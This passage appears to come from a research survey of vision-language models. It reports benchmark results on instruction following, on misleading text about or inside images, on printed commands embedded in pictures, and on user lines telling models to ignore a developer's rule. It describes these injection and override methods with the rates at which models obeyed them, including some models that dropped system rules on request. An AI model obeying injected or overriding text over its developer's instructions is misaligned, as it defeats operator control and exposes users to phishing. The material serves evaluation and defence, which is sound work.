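| Model | Training | Form questions, before and after | Perception questions, before and after |
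|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B | Ding and colleagues | 45.9 → 58.7 | 21 → 21 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Ding and colleagues | 42.7 → 55.2 | 40 → 43 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Xiao and colleagues | 61.3 → 65.0 | 51 → 52 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Xiao and colleagues | 51.6 → 55.9 | 34 → 33 |

Form scores rose by 4 to 13 points. Perception scores changed by at most 3 points, or three questions out of 100.

Gains also tend to be largest on the trainers' own test. Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 78.7% to 89.3% on MM-IFEval-Pro, whose questions came from the same process as the training data. It gained only about 3 points on MM-IFEval overall, 3 on IFEval and 2 on MIA-Bench. Its average over nine general benchmarks, including MMMU, barely changed (66.8 to 67.2).

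Training on constraints that refer to the picture improves VC-IFEval scores more. He and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 57.3 to 66.1 with preference training on such constraints, compared with 61.2 when they used Ding and colleagues' data. In both studies, the rejected answers that helped training least came from a model that had received the constraints but not the image.

### When the text contradicts the image

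In most current models, the system message, the user's words, any pasted document and the image all reach the language model as vectors in one sequence. Marker tokens separate the speakers' turns and enclose the image, but the network processes them like any other tokens. The architecture has no separate signal for which source has authority, so a model has to learn from its training examples which sources to trust and which instructions to follow.

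Models with cross-attention don't put image and text tokens in a single sequence. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) notes that Llama 3.2 Vision, for example, has no image tokens in its text sequence. Its cross-attention layers keep image and text separate, but they don't mark which one is right either.

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, tested ten models on questions about images accompanied by a short text. GPT-4o wrote a false description for each image that led to a wrong answer, and the prompt warned that the text might contain errors. The researchers then looked at questions to which a model gave different answers from the image alone and from the text alone, and computed

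text preference = answers that follow the text / (answers that follow the text + answers that follow the image)

The table shows results for false text, in per cent. The first three columns of figures are for VQAv2.

| Model | Accuracy without the text | Accuracy with false text | Text preference, VQAv2 | Text preference, DocVQA | Text preference, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9 | 68.2 | 9.6 | 3.2 | 29.1 |
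| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 70.8 | 27.1 | 18.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5 | 50.8 | 29.2 | 37.4 | 70.2 |
| Molmo-7B | 76.3 | 49.3 | 59.4 | 57.2 | 60.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5 | 28.7 | 85.5 | 87.8 | 84.2 |

Text preference can understate the loss of accuracy because it leaves out answers that match neither source. On VQAv2, Qwen2-VL-7B had nearly the same text preference as GPT-4o but lost 35 points of accuracy, while GPT-4o lost 8.

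Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text lowered its text preference only from 16.8% to 14.2%. Using a larger language model helped somewhat. In the LLaVA-NeXT family, text preference on VQAv2 fell from 85.5% with 7 billion parameters to 67.6% with 34 billion. Placing the text before the image made the bias worse. Deng and colleagues suspect the cause is the much larger amount of pure text in training. They reduced the bias by fine-tuning on images with added text.

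The bias matters for security. In one task, models had to identify a website's brand from a screenshot and the page's HTML, where a phishing site can insert a false brand name. When the HTML contained a false name, Molmo-7B's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 41.4%, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet were unaffected.

A model is sometimes right to follow the text over the picture, because pictures can mislead too. *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026) describes a test of whether a misleading picture draws models away from a correct answer in the text, using 5,540 image-text pairs.

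Models also rely more on the text when the picture is hard to read. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gave models a false number of objects in the prompt. The models corrected it when there were few objects but stopped as the number of objects grew, perhaps because they were less sure of their own count.

When a prompt contradicts what a model learned in training, the model tends to follow the prompt if the question names the subject, but not if it shows a picture of it. Suppose a prompt states that a famous tower is in Rome, when it is really in another city. If the question names the tower, models tend to answer Rome. If the question shows a photograph of the tower instead, they tend to give the city they learned in training. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) found this difference in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*. They explain that a model takes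 longer to identify something in a picture than a name in text, so the new information arrives too late to suppress the remembered answer. Step-by-step reasoning did not seem to remove the difference.

### Words inside the image that read like a command

Because a model can read text in a picture, such as the total on a receipt, it may also treat a printed sentence as a request.

Xiao and colleagues tested this with pictures of clearly legible printed tasks. The user asks only for a transcription, so the model should copy out the task without doing it. In one example, Qwen3-VL-8B replied "Negative" instead of copying the printed request to classify a restaurant review as positive, negative or neutral. A program marks the response as correct if it differs from the printed text by less than about a tenth of its characters.

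The table shows how adding these items changed the overall MM-IFEval-Pro score, in per cent.

| Model | Without printed commands | With printed commands |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL-7B | 71.4 | 64.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 70.5 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81.2 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 74.6 | 74.5 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 73.4 | 76.8 |

These scores combine the printed commands with ordinary instructions, so a six-point drop does not mean that a model obeyed 6% of the commands. Qwen3.5-35B's score did not change, so it must have failed about a quarter of the new items, the same share as for ordinary constraints.

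Reinforcement learning on similar examples corrected Qwen3-VL-8B's answer about the restaurant review. But the overall score was only slightly higher when the training data included printed commands (89.3) than when it didn't (88.4).

Printed words can also mislead a model without giving a command. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026) inserted misleading text into photographs and asked which country they showed. GPT-4o mini followed the text in 56.8% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 37.7%. When asked whether the text fitted the scene, GPT-4o mini flagged only 13.9% of the altered photographs and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 35.2%.

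### Whether newer models resist better

Models have improved most clearly at following the system message when a user contradicts it. Yeo and Kim added a line to each question telling the model to ignore the developer's rule. The table shows the percentage of the time that models still obeyed the rule.

| Model | User's request fits the rule | User says to ignore the rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 52.5 | 30.4 |
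| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | 79.4 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B (2025) | 34.8 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (2025) | 60.9 | 8.4 |

GPT-5.4 followed the rule almost as often with the conflict as without it. The largest Qwen3-VL model tested broke the rule more often than the smallest. Yeo and Kim attribute this to the larger model being better at following the user. A polite personal excuse also lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's rate of following the rule from 55.1% to 25.5%. Reasoning before answering generally helped the GPT-5.4 models but often made the Claude models worse, especially in conflicts.

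The evidence of improvement is weaker for conflicts between text and image. The open models that Lyu and colleagues tested in 2026 corrected a false sentence about a photograph only half the time, and *SIGNPOST-Bench* reports these rates for two models from 2024 and 2025. Both tested smaller or older models than GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so their results do not show how often the leading models of late 2026 follow false text.
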